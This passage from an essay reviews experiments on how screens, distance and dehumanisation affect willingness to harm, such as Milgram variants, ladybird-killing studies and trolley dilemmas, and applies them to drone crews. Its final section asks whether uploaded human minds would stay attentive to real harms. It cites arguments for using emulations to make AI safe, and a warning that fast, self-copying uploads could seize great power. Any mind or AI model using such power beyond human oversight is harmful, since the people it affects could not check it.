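| Voice feedback | Learner in another room, protesting loudly enough to hear | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Proximity | Learner in the same room, visible and audible | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Touch | As above, but the volunteer had to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

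Hearing the man's protests through the wall made almost no difference to whether volunteers obeyed, but far fewer obeyed when he was in the room with them. Four fewer men obeyed in the touch version than when he was only in the room, a difference that could easily be chance. The touch version also changed the task, since holding a struggling man's hand down is harder than pressing a switch.

Milgram also varied the distance of the person giving the orders. When the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only nine of forty volunteers obeyed to the end. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him that they were following the procedure. Distance weakened authority as well as concern for the victim. A Reaper crew hears the controller and the troops but not the victim, a combination that favours obedience over concern for the victim.

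The main criticism of these figures is that many volunteers may not have believed the shocks were real. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued this in 1968, and in Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire only a little over half said they had fully believed the learner was in pain. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues published an analysis that Milgram's assistant had made at the time. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed had given weaker shocks on average than those who did not. Pain is easier to doubt when the learner is behind a wall than when he is within arm's reach, so disbelief may explain part of the apparent effect of distance. Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009 doesn't settle this, because volunteers could hear but not see the learner and the distance didn't vary.

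In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) removed the uncertainty about what participants believed by using a computer-generated woman in a virtual reality room as the learner. All 34 participants knew she wasn't real. Twenty-three saw and heard her protest, while the other eleven met her briefly and then received only her answers as text. All eleven in the text group gave all twenty shocks, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see her. With groups this small, that difference could be chance. The groups differed more clearly in how they felt. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the eleven, and heart rates kept rising through the session only in the group who saw her. Two participants stressed the correct answer as they read out the options, to help her.

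People reacted this way to a woman they knew was imaginary, so an image can arouse concern without anyone being physically there. But the woman in the text version never protested, so the experiment can't show whether seeing her mattered or only learning that she wanted to stop.

### Ladybirds in a grinder

In *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017), Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and colleagues describe an experiment about killing through a video link. They chose ladybirds because people often think them cute or lucky and might hesitate to kill them. The researchers told students that they were testing a machine that could help produce dye or biological samples. An assistant demonstrated the machine, a convincing fake in which a conveyor belt appeared to carry ladybirds into a grinder. Each student then received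 ten ladybirds in clear plastic capsules, with instructions to kill at least two and as many more as they liked.

Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from a different room, where they saw and heard it over a video call. Half of the remote students believed the machine was fairly near, and half believed it was across the country in Virginia. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* places the nearer machine in the same building and gives the number of students as 317, but the university's own report, CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), places that machine elsewhere in California and gives the number of recruits as more than 330. Both report that students killed more ladybirds over the video call, and that believing the machine was in Virginia did not significantly increase the number.

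This suggests that mediation mattered more than distance. The remote groups had the same picture, sound and controls, and differed only in how far away they thought the insects were. If distance had been responsible, the students who believed the machine was in Virginia should have killed the most insects. Instead, the increase came between the students beside the machine and those using a screen. But the remote students also had a wall between them and the insects. No group watched the machine on a screen in the same room or through a window, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the device from that of the wall.

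The effect on killing looks less certain since the same laboratory repeated the experiment. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, including Rutchick, 2026) compared only students in the same room as the machine with students in a different room. Of 219 students, two withdrew on hearing what the task was and two more on seeing the machine. The researchers excluded another ten who had not believed in the killing, and analysed the remaining 205. Beyond the two ladybirds everyone had to kill, the remote students killed 4.96 on average and those beside the machine killed 4.37.

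That difference was not statistically significant. The standardised effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores) was 0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.46, so the true effect could be zero or moderate. If it is 0.18, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four. The repeat doesn't refute the 2017 result, but an unqualified claim that screens make people kill more would rest on one significant finding from one laboratory.

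The groups differed more clearly in their feelings. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, the remote students averaged 5.06 and the others 5.91, an effect size of 0.42. The 2017 study had found the reverse, a significant difference in killing but not in emotion, although both differences ran in the same direction in both studies. Katz and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which remoteness makes people feel less bad and people who feel less bad kill more. The data fit the model, but the students reported their feelings only after they had finished, and someone who had just ground up ten ladybirds may have wanted to believe that it hadn't been so upsetting.

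The students at the screen also felt farther from the insects and the machine (an effect of 0.59), but they did not find the task significantly less real or vivid than the students beside the machine did. The second result is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that screens make victims seem unreal, and it does not support that claim.

Katz and colleagues suggest that remoteness might protect against PTSD in people who kill, partly because the diagnosis usually excludes trauma seen on a screen. However, that exclusion doesn't cover drone crews.

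*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, which concerns a similar task with a coffee grinder, contains a reasonable defence of using insects in place of human victims. Killing an insect is irreversible, unlike giving a non-lethal shock, and most adults think it wrong to some degree, yet it distresses volunteers much less than apparently torturing someone. The students' behaviour in the ladybird experiment suggests that their reluctance was mild. Only four of 219 withdrew before the killing started, and even those sitting beside the machine killed more than six of their ten ladybirds on average. The experiment therefore tests how a screen affects a mild reluctance. The effect on a strong reluctance might be smaller, because it is harder to shift, or larger, because there is more of it to lose.

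What the video link conveys also matters less with a ladybird, which has no expression to read and can't plead. With a person, the link may convey much of what makes someone hesitate, or almost none of it, depending on the camera and microphone. A task that takes a few minutes can't show what happens to someone who watches a man and his children for weeks. The ladybird studies are best taken as evidence that a video link can make killing less distressing when the killer has no history with the victim.

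### Patients on a screen and blurred faces

Two experiments used human beings, but the harm was much milder. In *Making Decisions From a Distance* (2015), Min Kyung Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish asked people to advise a young woman about her medical treatment, either across a table or by video. She was working for the researchers, and her illnesses were invented. In one case she had to choose between a painless treatment, after which the problem had a 20 to 25 per cent chance of returning, and a very painful one that almost always worked. In the other she could add a drug to her allergy treatment, with an 85 per cent chance of gaining two years without symptoms and a 15 per cent chance of losing two.

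Overall, the video link made no significant difference to the advice. The researchers then divided people into those with an "interdependent" view of themselves, who define themselves mainly through their relationships, and those with an "independent" view, who do so through their own qualities and achievements. In the interdependent group, 44 per cent recommended the painful treatment face to face and 91 per cent over video. The figures for the risky drug were 66 and 100 per cent. The independent group's advice did not differ significantly between the two settings, and most of them recommended the painful treatment in both.

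The rise from 44 to 91 per cent is based on a small sample. Seventy-four people took part, but the researchers excluded 28 who had become suspicious or failed an attention check. The remaining 46 were spread across four groups, so each percentage describes only about a dozen people. The painful treatment is also not clearly the worse choice. Lee and colleagues treat recommending it as a sign of dehumanisation, meaning insensitivity to the patient's pain, but a caring friend might recommend it because it works. On their questionnaire, people on video did not describe her as any less human, and they reported putting more effort into judging her situation.

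Interdependent people reported less feeling for the woman on video than face to face, even though participants who saw her on video spent as much of their time looking at her as those who met her in person. Interdependent people may normally rely on small social signals that the video conveyed poorly. If so, the same screen could reduce some operators' concern but not others', and an average across all of them would hide the difference. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with enough people to test this.

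In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) showed participants their partners on a screen and varied only how clearly the partners' faces appeared. Participants played the Dictator Game, in which one person divides a sum of money, here two dollars, and the partner has to accept the result. Some faces were clear, while software had pixelated others into coarse coloured squares. The researchers paid out real money for only one randomly chosen round.

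In the first study, 200 people completed the task, and each saw either only clear faces or only blurred ones. Those who saw blurred faces gave their partners about 14 cents less per round. In the second, 211 people saw both kinds and gave blurred partners 29 cents less. In the third, 200 people talked to each partner for 30 seconds on a video call, with a filter that tracked the face, and gave blurred partners 17 cents less. Köbis and colleagues estimate that blurring increased selfishness by about 15 per cent overall. The first study is probably the fairest guide, because people who see both kinds of face can guess what the researchers are studying.

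This is the firmest finding so far about the channel itself, because the result was repeated three times. However, it holds for taking money from someone, not for every choice made at someone's expense. Participants also divided two dollars between their partner and the World Food Programme, keeping nothing for themselves. Blurring did not affect the split in the first study, moved money towards the charity in the second, and moved it towards the partner in the third. Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation.

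The finding that hiding only the face made people less generous raises a concern about the proposal to mask victims with graphics on drone crews' screens. Sharing pocket money is very different from firing a missile, and the graphics would appear only after launch, so the finding may not apply. But an ordinary infrared feed already shows people without faces, so a Reaper crew using it is always in something like the blurred condition. The Ukrainian pilot Havinskyi was in a similar position when he chose never to look at a face.

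### Victims who seem to deserve it

In the Dictator Game, the partner has done nothing wrong and the player gains by being mean, whereas drone crews usually believe that their targets are guilty of something. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that this difference changes the role of dehumanisation, by which they mean failing to see that someone has a mind and can plan, suffer, love and hate. Overlooking a victim's mind makes it easier to harm him for gain. But people who think they are punishing someone need to see him as having a mind, because only a being with a mind can deserve punishment and understand it.

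Rai and colleagues ran five online experiments with American participants. These measured attitudes and imagined acts, so they are weaker evidence about conduct than the experiments with ladybirds or money. One experiment asked 101 people about drone strikes. Half of them rated their approval of strikes that kill Iraqi civilians as collateral damage, and then rated how much of a mind the civilians had. The less of a mind they granted the civilians, the more they approved of the strikes (a correlation of −0.34). The other half answered the same questions about strikes on Islamic State terrorists, and their two ratings were not significantly correlated.

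Another experiment, with 363 people, varied how human the victim seemed. Participants imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for two million dollars or to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. The researchers described him either as a man or as John, aged 29, who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure. When the motive was money, people were more willing to hurt the anonymous man, scoring 4.64 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.90 for John, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. When the motive was punishment, the description made no difference.

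The comparison between the two motives is the weak point, because Rai and colleagues' theory requires the description to matter more for money than for punishment, and the test of that difference fell short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.086). Two further experiments give the theory some support by testing whether imagining harm changes how people rate the victim's mind. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for ten dollars then rated his mind lower. Those who imagined doing it to punish a sleeping man rated his mind higher than people who had only read about him.

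FORRT's online register of replications, in its entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, lists one attempt to repeat the work, which succeeded. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempt as one of 26 online studies repeated with much larger samples. The project repeated only one finding from each paper, so the success doesn't cover all five experiments. Among the studies that replicated, effects averaged only about 70 per cent of their original size.

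If Rai and colleagues are right, a sharper image or a more human label will do little to restrain a crew that believes its target is a murderer. The crew may see him as fully human and want to kill him partly for that reason. The result also gives some support to Peter Lee, who interpreted a sensor operator's condemnation of Islamic State as a moral judgement, whereas Bandura interpreted it as dehumanisation.

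There is more hope of protecting bystanders. Crews don't think a child in the courtyard deserves to die, and can accept her death only for the sake of some other goal. Dehumanisation seems to make this kind of harm easier, so showing her clearly, or reminding the crew that a compound is somebody's house, could protect her.

An innocent man whom the crew takes for a militant, as the Uruzgan crew took the travellers, gets no such protection. Restraint towards him depends heavily on how the institution tests the evidence against him. (Many strikes also aim to stop an attack, which is neither profit nor punishment, and these experiments leave that motive untested.)

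### Whether the outcome feels like one's own doing

An operator can see the victim clearly and still feel that someone else caused the death. Psychologists call the experience of controlling an event through one's own actions the sense of agency, and they measure it in two ways. One is to ask people afterwards how far they caused something. The other uses an illusion of timing called intentional binding. When people deliberately press a key and a sound follows, they tend to perceive the two events as closer together than they were. The effect weakens or reverses when the movement is involuntary, so researchers treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign that the person felt, without having to think about it, that they caused the outcome.

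In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), Didion, Garaialde and Coyle used both methods on people who gave a computer an order. They built on work by Pfister and colleagues, in which one person pressed a button to signal another to press a second button. Neither person showed binding for what the second button caused. This is a small laboratory version of the divided responsibility that Bandura feared in drone strikes.

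Didion and colleagues replaced the second person with a computer. In their main experiment, 50 people played a simple online game in which a ghost could win or lose points. In some rounds they pressed an arrow key, the computer said "left" or "right" to match, and the ghost moved that way. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random. Participants estimated the time either from their key press to the computer's voice or from the voice to the ghost's movement.

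Participants underestimated the gap before the voice, but not the gap before the movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's reply but not over the final outcome. Whether the order had been specific made no difference. When asked directly, however, most people who had chosen the direction said they had caused the movement, while most who had pressed the space bar said they hadn't. An earlier experiment, with 36 people and a more complicated chain of events, produced a similar pattern of time estimates, but its participants were not asked whether they had caused the outcome.

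The finding about feelings is less secure than the one about judgements. Participants estimated only the interval between the computer's voice and the ghost's movement, never the whole interval from their own key press, so binding might be weak in that last step even if they felt that the movement was theirs. Didion and colleagues also tested adjusted scores that average about zero across all the trials. The safer conclusion is that people felt less agency over the last step than over the one before it, rather than none at all.

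For an operator, the gap between feeling and judgement matters most when orders pass through software or other people. A controller who clears a strike may not feel that he caused the explosion, but he can still work out that it would not have happened without him. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers prompt users to think about their responsibility, because the feeling may not arise by itself. Their results suggest that giving people a real and specific choice helps. Someone who only presses "continue" on whatever the computer has selected is closer to the players with the space bar, who were largely right to deny having caused anything.

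These players were a few centimetres from the computer. In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) tested whether great distance changes how people experience a machine that they control directly. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, 24 people used hand controllers to make a robot arm move a bottle about 40 centimetres, once with a robot in the same room and once with a robot in Japan, some 10,000 kilometres away. They watched both robots on a monitor, so the screen stayed the same while the distance changed. The ladybird studies did not include this arrangement.

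Participants rated the robot in Japan 4.17 and the one in the room 4.88 on a seven-point scale where 1 meant "like a video game". They also worried slightly less about accidentally hurting the researcher beside the robot in Japan. Neither difference was statistically significant. One participant said knowing the distant machine was "an actual robot" inspired awe.

That fits Rutchick's finding that it made little difference whether the machine was in Virginia or nearby, but 24 people are too few to show that distance has no effect, and both differences were in the direction critics of remote action would expect. The two robots were also different models, and the link to Japan added a delay of about a second. Capy and colleagues asked how the robots seemed to people and didn't measure the sense of agency itself. Their question about hurting the researcher is closer to measuring moral engagement,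 since it concerns whether the operator notices a possible harm. But the researcher beside each robot was visible on the monitor and had an emergency stop button, so participants had good reason not to worry much in either case.

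## Experiments on distance in moral judgment and in helping

An operator who notices that someone may get hurt still has to judge how much that matters. Psychologists have studied whether distance changes this judgment, mostly by asking people about imagined wrongs and victims. Their participants harm nobody and usually help nobody, so these studies provide weaker evidence about conduct than the ladybird experiment or Milgram's. But a researcher can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same, which makes it easier to separate the effect of distance from the effects of things that usually come with it.

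### Abstract thoughts about distant things

Construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, is the most influential account of how psychological distance affects thinking. It holds that people think about near things concretely and about distant things abstractly. For example, a year before a wedding, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The same prediction applies to all four kinds of psychological distance.

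Under the theory, a pilot thousands of miles from a target may think of him abstractly, which could make the pilot either more or less careful. Abstract thought might make him more careful by helping him hold on to a principle, such as never killing someone who threatens nobody, when a controller's excitement might otherwise sway him. But it might also reduce the man to "a fighter", or draw the pilot's attention to why he is firing (to protect the troops) and away from how the man will die, and either would make the pilot less careful.

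Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, predicted that people would rely more on moral principles and less on details when judging acts from a distance. They asked participants to judge acts such as sex between a brother and sister who use contraception, expecting those judging from a distance to focus on the incest and give less weight to the contraception. Participants condemned the wrongs more harshly when they imagined them further in the future or from someone else's perspective. They also gave more praise to distant good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child.

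Four years later Han Gong and Douglas Medin of Northwestern University found the reverse. They used the same stories but varied how abstractly people thought instead of the distance. To prompt abstract thinking, they had about seventeen students write down why they would look after their health, then the reason for that reason, and so on. To prompt concrete thinking, they had a similar number write down how they would do it, in ever smaller steps. The concrete thinkers condemned the acts more, averaging 3.67 on a scale where 5 meant extremely unacceptable, compared with 2.55 for the abstract thinkers. In another small experiment, concrete thinkers also praised good deeds more. Gong and Medin then repeated one of the original distance studies and still got the opposite result. They worked with Eyal to find out why, but could not.

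Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, ran four larger studies to settle the matter. Distance in time had no consistent effect. Social distance made judgments harsher, as Eyal and colleagues had found, but so did thinking concretely, as Gong and Medin had found. These results are hard to explain with one theory. If distance makes people harsher by making them think abstractly, abstract thinking alone should also make them harsher, but it made them less harsh.

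The participants in these experiments were judging other people's acts. So even if people reliably judge distant wrongs more harshly, that would not show that distance makes a drone crew more restrained. If a crew watches a militant beat a villager and condemns him more harshly because he is far away, it may be more willing to kill him.

### Testing the theory's basic claim

All of this assumes that distance makes people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of that assumption by 78 laboratories on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions, such as putting a key in the lock or securing the house for locking a door. Each person took part in one of four experiments, each of which varied a different kind of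 distance. Two of the experiments repeated well-known studies, and the other two adapted the same method because the researchers could find no suitable study to repeat.

| Kind of distance | Original effect (*d*) | New effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social relation | no original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
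| Likelihood | no original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

A positive number means people chose more abstract descriptions of distant things, as the theory predicts. The effect of distance in time was less than a tenth of its original size. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions also tended to sound nicer, and people preferred those for people they were close to. Once Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect of social distance disappeared.

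The result for spatial distance matters most for remote operators. Participants who imagined something happening far away chose 8.41 abstract descriptions on average, compared with 8.31 for those who imagined it nearby. They rated the far place as much farther away (an effect size of 1.22), so they had noticed the difference in distance, but the effect on their choices was only 0.04. An ordinary experiment would need more than 18,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and the typical earlier experiment had 70.

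Defenders of the theory dispute the result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, objects that many participants were inattentive or were not tested in their native language, that the translations were flawed, and that some changes of distance were weak or confusing. Its reanalysis of some of the data, together with a new study, did find an effect of distance in time. Some of these complaints are reasonable, because about one participant in six failed a comprehension check. But excluding those participants barely changed the results for space, and the commentary's new evidence concerns time, whereas a pilot in Nevada who watches a target live is separated from it mostly by spatial and social distance.

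The theory has also done badly in other tests. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a conference presentation from June 2025, covered replications of 20 randomly chosen published studies, with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate.

So there is little reason to think that distance itself makes operators see people abstractly. The picture may still have that effect, but an infrared image would hide a person's face just as much if the operator were in the next room.

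### Pushing a man or opening a trapdoor

Philosophers have long used stories about a runaway trolley to study when people think killing is acceptable. In the switch version, the trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people approve of turning it. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people disapprove of pushing him, although the act kills one person and saves five in both versions.

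In the footbridge dilemma, someone can save five people from a trolley by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Unlike someone who diverts a trolley with a switch, the person pushing is close to the victim, touches him, and uses their own strength. In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues tested these differences separately by varying how the agent made the man fall. When the agent pushed him by hand, 31 per cent of participants approved, compared with 33 per cent when the agent used a pole. When the agent stood on the bridge and flipped a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, 59 per cent approved. Moving the switch away from the bridge raised approval only to 63 per cent.

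Touch and distance therefore made little difference, but personal force mattered. Greene and his colleagues use this term for force that comes from the agent's own muscles and strikes the victim, whether through a hand or a rigid object such as a pole. The small effect of distance agrees with the ladybird experiment, where believing that the machine was farther away also made little difference.

Personal force does not always count against an act. In another version, the agent has to run along a narrow bridge to reach a switch that will save the five, and knocks a man off it to his death on the way. About 81 per cent of participants approved. They objected to force mainly when the agent used the victim as a tool to save the others.

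In 2022, Bence Bago, Balazs Aczel and colleagues published a repeat of these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Personal force made killing less acceptable in all three groups of countries, which the researchers labelled Eastern, Southern and Western. In the Western group, personal force also had a larger effect when the agent used the victim as a means, as Greene had found. In the other two groups, the evidence for this larger effect was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Overall, these experiments have replicated much better than those on construal-level theory.

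A joystick counts as a switch under Greene's definition because the operator's muscles don't supply the force that hits the victim. A Reaper pilot pulls a trigger, but a rocket motor and an explosive charge supply the force. The pilot of an FPV drone steers it all the way to the victim's body, but electric motors carry it there. However, a rifle is a switch in the same sense, because gunpowder drives the bullet. If the absence of personal force makes killing easier, it does so for most infantrymen too, and drone pilots differ in this respect only from people who kill with a bayonet or their hands.

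Greene's definition may not capture everything that makes a push feel wrong. Someone holding a pole feels the victim resist, and the victim moves as the hands move. A remote machine can reproduce both. For example, an operator's controls could copy her arm movements to a robot on the footbridge and press back against her hands when the robot meets the man's weight. She would go through every motion of pushing, but her muscles would supply none of the force that kills him. Greene's definition would survive if people judged her like someone who opens a trapdoor. If they judged her like the man with the pole, the feeling of pushing would matter more than the source of the force. Whether a remote action resembled a push would then depend on the interface, and an FPV drone, which the pilot steers continuously, would come closer to one than a bomb that the pilot only releases.

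It is unclear how relevant the footbridge case is to drone strikes. The man on the bridge is innocent, and the agent needs his body to stop the trolley. In a drone strike, a militant is killed because the crew thinks he is dangerous, while a bystander is killed as a side effect. The bystander's death is closer to the case of the runner on the narrow bridge, where the use of force bothered people much less.

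People may also act differently from how they judge a story. In 2018 Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told students that a machine was about to shock five mice, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Of the students who only imagined the situation, 66 per cent said they would press the button. Of those who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed it, and their answers to trolley-style questions did not predict who would.

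### Whether distance ought to matter

If distance does change people's judgments, it may be distorting them, or people may be responding to something morally relevant. Philosophers disagree about which is true of helping. In the 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that he should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer argued from a general principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies regardless of distance, so he concluded that we have the same duty to a starving child on another continent. He accepted that we may be more likely to help someone nearby, but denied that this shows we have more reason to.

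Frances Kamm replies that the pond and the famine differ in too many ways to show this. The pond has one child and only one person who can save her, whereas a famine has many victims and many possible helpers. Kamm holds everything except distance equal, and she thinks that a difference remains. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, her reason is that what is close to a human being "looms larger" than what is far away, and that morality allows people to act from that point of view. If they do, they acquire strong duties to help those near them.

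This reply faces a difficulty because a screen can make someone far away loom large. A Reaper crew may see a wounded man on another continent more clearly than one two streets from their base. If the duty comes from how large he looms, the camera can create it, and physical distance is irrelevant. If the duty comes from physical distance alone, it is hard to see why the agent's point of view should justify it.

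Kamm and Singer disagree about whether distance affects how much people must do for others, but Kamm's argument does not imply that anyone may kill a stranger because he is far away. If a screen or a long distance makes people readier to kill, both philosophers can call that an error. Whether it is also an error to feel less obliged to rescue someone on a screen depends on which of them is right.

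### Very long arms

Kamm also asked where distance should be measured from. She imagined standing in one part of India with arms long enough to reach a child drowning at the other end. It seems she should pull the child out, just as if she were beside the pond. Remote machines give people something like those arms. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann of the University of Göttingen tested how people judge someone who has such arms.

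Nagel and Waldmann first tested whether physical distance affects how obliged people think someone is to help a victim. Their five experiments, published in 2013, controlled for other differences that usually come with distance. Someone nearby normally learns about the suffering more directly, is more likely to belong to the same group as the victim, and can do more good. With these differences controlled, distance by itself did not affect judgments of obligation.

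Their later article, "On having very long arms" (2016), kept the agent far from the victims and varied only the distance between the victims and the means of helping. Suppose an engineer in Berlin can switch on a pump by remote control to save people from a flood in Indonesia. The pump is beside the flooded village in one version and far from it in the other. In studies with this structure, participants judged the agent more obliged to help when the means were close to the victims.

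Nagel and Waldmann then reported 20 experiments on the reasons for this effect. Their pooled analysis suggested that people assume that means close to the victims will work better, and that they see the agent as more personally involved in what is happening there.

The assumption about effectiveness is a sensible reason for a stronger obligation, and Singer and Kamm could both accept it. If the pump beside the village is more likely to work, the engineer can do more good by switching it on. It is less obvious that involvement should matter, because someone whose machine happens to be at the flood did not cause the flood and may know no more about it than anyone else.

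A case in which two drones are equally effective would help to separate the influence of distance from that of effectiveness. Both drones might carry medicine for an injured man, with one hovering over him and the other fifty miles away. The near drone would need ten minutes to unlock its cargo, so both would deliver the medicine at the same moment with the same chance of success. If people still thought the near drone's operator had the stronger duty to help, effectiveness could not be the whole reason.

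These findings suggest that a remote operator need not seem like a mere onlooker. A Reaper crew's aircraft may be directly above a village for days, and people would probably judge the crew to be more involved in the village's troubles than a news viewer watching the same footage. But the participants in these studies were judging other people, and the crew themselves may not feel the obligation that others would assign to them. They would also have few ways to meet it with an aircraft that carries only cameras and weapons.

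Experiments described in Greene's *Moral Tribes* (2013) suggest that distance matters even when the information is the same. Greene ran them with Jay Musen, then his student. Some participants imagined that they were on holiday in a poor country after a typhoon and could help by giving money to the relief effort. Others imagined that they were at home while a friend on that holiday showed them the destruction through a smartphone, with live sound and pictures. Of those who imagined being there, 68 per cent said they had an obligation to help, compared with 34 per cent of those who imagined watching.

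This is a large difference, and the money would have done as much good from either place. However, the person at home has a friend there who could also give, and may think the duty falls first on the friend. Visitors may also feel that they owe something to a country that is hosting them. Nagel and Waldmann's results make it likely that these factors explain at least part of the difference, though they can't show how much.

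*How far is the suffering?* (Kogut, Ritov and colleagues, 2018) found that greater psychological distance made people less willing to help anonymous victims, but not particular, identified ones. The third of its three studies used real donations, so the evidence isn't limited to what people say they would do. If the same holds for remote work, an operator who knows who someone is may be as willing to help that person from far away as from nearby. Distance could still make the operator less willing to help a casualty who appears on a thermal camera only as a warm shape.

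### Moving innocent victims away

In all these studies the researchers set the distance and looked at the moral response. People may also distance themselves from a victim because of their moral response. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 studies in *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality*. They started from the psychologist Melvin Lerner's idea that people need to believe the world is fair. Innocent suffering threatens that belief. People can protect it by deciding that the victim deserved to suffer, but they can also treat the injustice as happening in a different world from their own.

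In the first study, 101 people in Britain read six short stories about someone who suffered a deserved or undeserved misfortune. After each story they placed the word "You" in a blank space, nearer to or farther from the victim's name, to show how similar their values were to the victim's. They put themselves farther from the victims whose suffering was undeserved. Later studies found that this distancing did not depend on blaming the victims or thinking less of them. It did depend on the victims' innocence, which suggests that people weren't simply avoiding unpleasant stories.

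In two of the studies, Dawtry and colleagues tested the reverse effect, of distance on judgments of unfairness. They showed another person's name either close to the participant's position in the space or far from it. Participants judged the same misfortune to be more unfair when the name was close. Someone who pushes a victim away may therefore come to see what happened as less unfair, which would make it easier to keep the victim at a distance.

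For remote killing, this would differ from most of the mechanisms on Bandura's list. An operator could accept that a dead farmer was innocent and fully human, yet come to feel that the farmer belonged to another world. That might be particularly easy for someone who drives home through Nevada after a shift. It would also complicate any survey that asked crews how distant the people on their screens felt, because operators who had killed a bystander might report greater distance as a result of the killing, even if she had seemed close to them before it.

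In these studies, distance was the gap between words on a screen, which represented how alike two people are, and the participants had read about misfortunes they did not cause. Guilt might make people place a victim farther away, or it might keep the victim close, as it seems to have done for operators who can't stop seeing the dead. Researchers could test this by asking trainee crews to use such a display to place themselves relative to the people they have been watching, once before a simulated strike and again after learning that they had hit the wrong house.

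## Whether an uploaded human mind would stay attentive to real harms

Drone pilots and the volunteers in these experiments still have bodies in the physical world when the screen is off. An uploaded mind would have no such body and might live mostly in a virtual world. Some people nevertheless hope to trust such minds with great power. Any claim about how an upload would behave rests on argument, because the only relevant evidence comes from people with bodies.

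### How an upload would perceive and act

In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) distinguish the computer that runs an emulation from the body through which the emulation experiences the world. Software would replace the nerves that carry signals between a biological brain and its body. Engineers would feed the emulation the signals that a retina or fingertip would have sent, and turn its motor signals into movement. They already do a little of this with artificial limbs.

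The body at the other end could be a robot or a simulation. Through a robot's cameras and motors, the upload could see and act in a physical place while its emulation ran somewhere safe. If the body were simulated, its surroundings would be too, and the upload would interact with physical people only when someone connected it to a camera, a machine or a message service. Linssen and Lemmens expect uploads to switch between bodies. They also argue that an upload would always need some kind of body, because the brain's systems for planning and judgement are closely linked to those for sensing and moving.

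People readily adopt remote bodies. Linssen and Lemmens cite work on telepresence robots, which are little more than a camera and microphone on wheels. Someone who steers one soon feels present where the robot is, although a delay in the link spoils the feeling. If an experimenter holds the robot over a cliff, the operator's skin reacts as it would to a threat to their own body. This reaction is evidence of concern for the robot, but not for people it might harm.

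Suppose an uploaded engineer runs a dam. She watches the river through cameras, opens the gates with a virtual lever and can telephone the campsite downstream. Her house, her friends and her evening walks are all virtual. If she opens the gates while people are camping below, they will drown.

### Why people want to trust uploads, and how far off they are

Many researchers fear that a very capable artificial intelligence would not share human values. The essay *Digital people could make AI safer* proposes emulation as a solution, because digital people would be more powerful than biological humans but would keep human values. Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco brain emulation company, likewise writes in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that a successful upload could run faster than real time to keep up with AI and would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships,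 and moral intuitions".

Others have been more cautious. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon thought emulation might help people build safe AI but did not regard it as a stable end state. In May 2024, 60 experts met in Berkeley to discuss whether emulation and related technologies could help, according to Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment*. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to build partial emulations first, and that these would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that uploads that can think fast and copy themselves could become very powerful, and that nobody can assume they would behave well.

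The case for trusting uploads requires that they stay attentive to real harms, as well as start with good values. The engineer's kindness protects the campers only if she still notices and cares about them after years in her virtual house.

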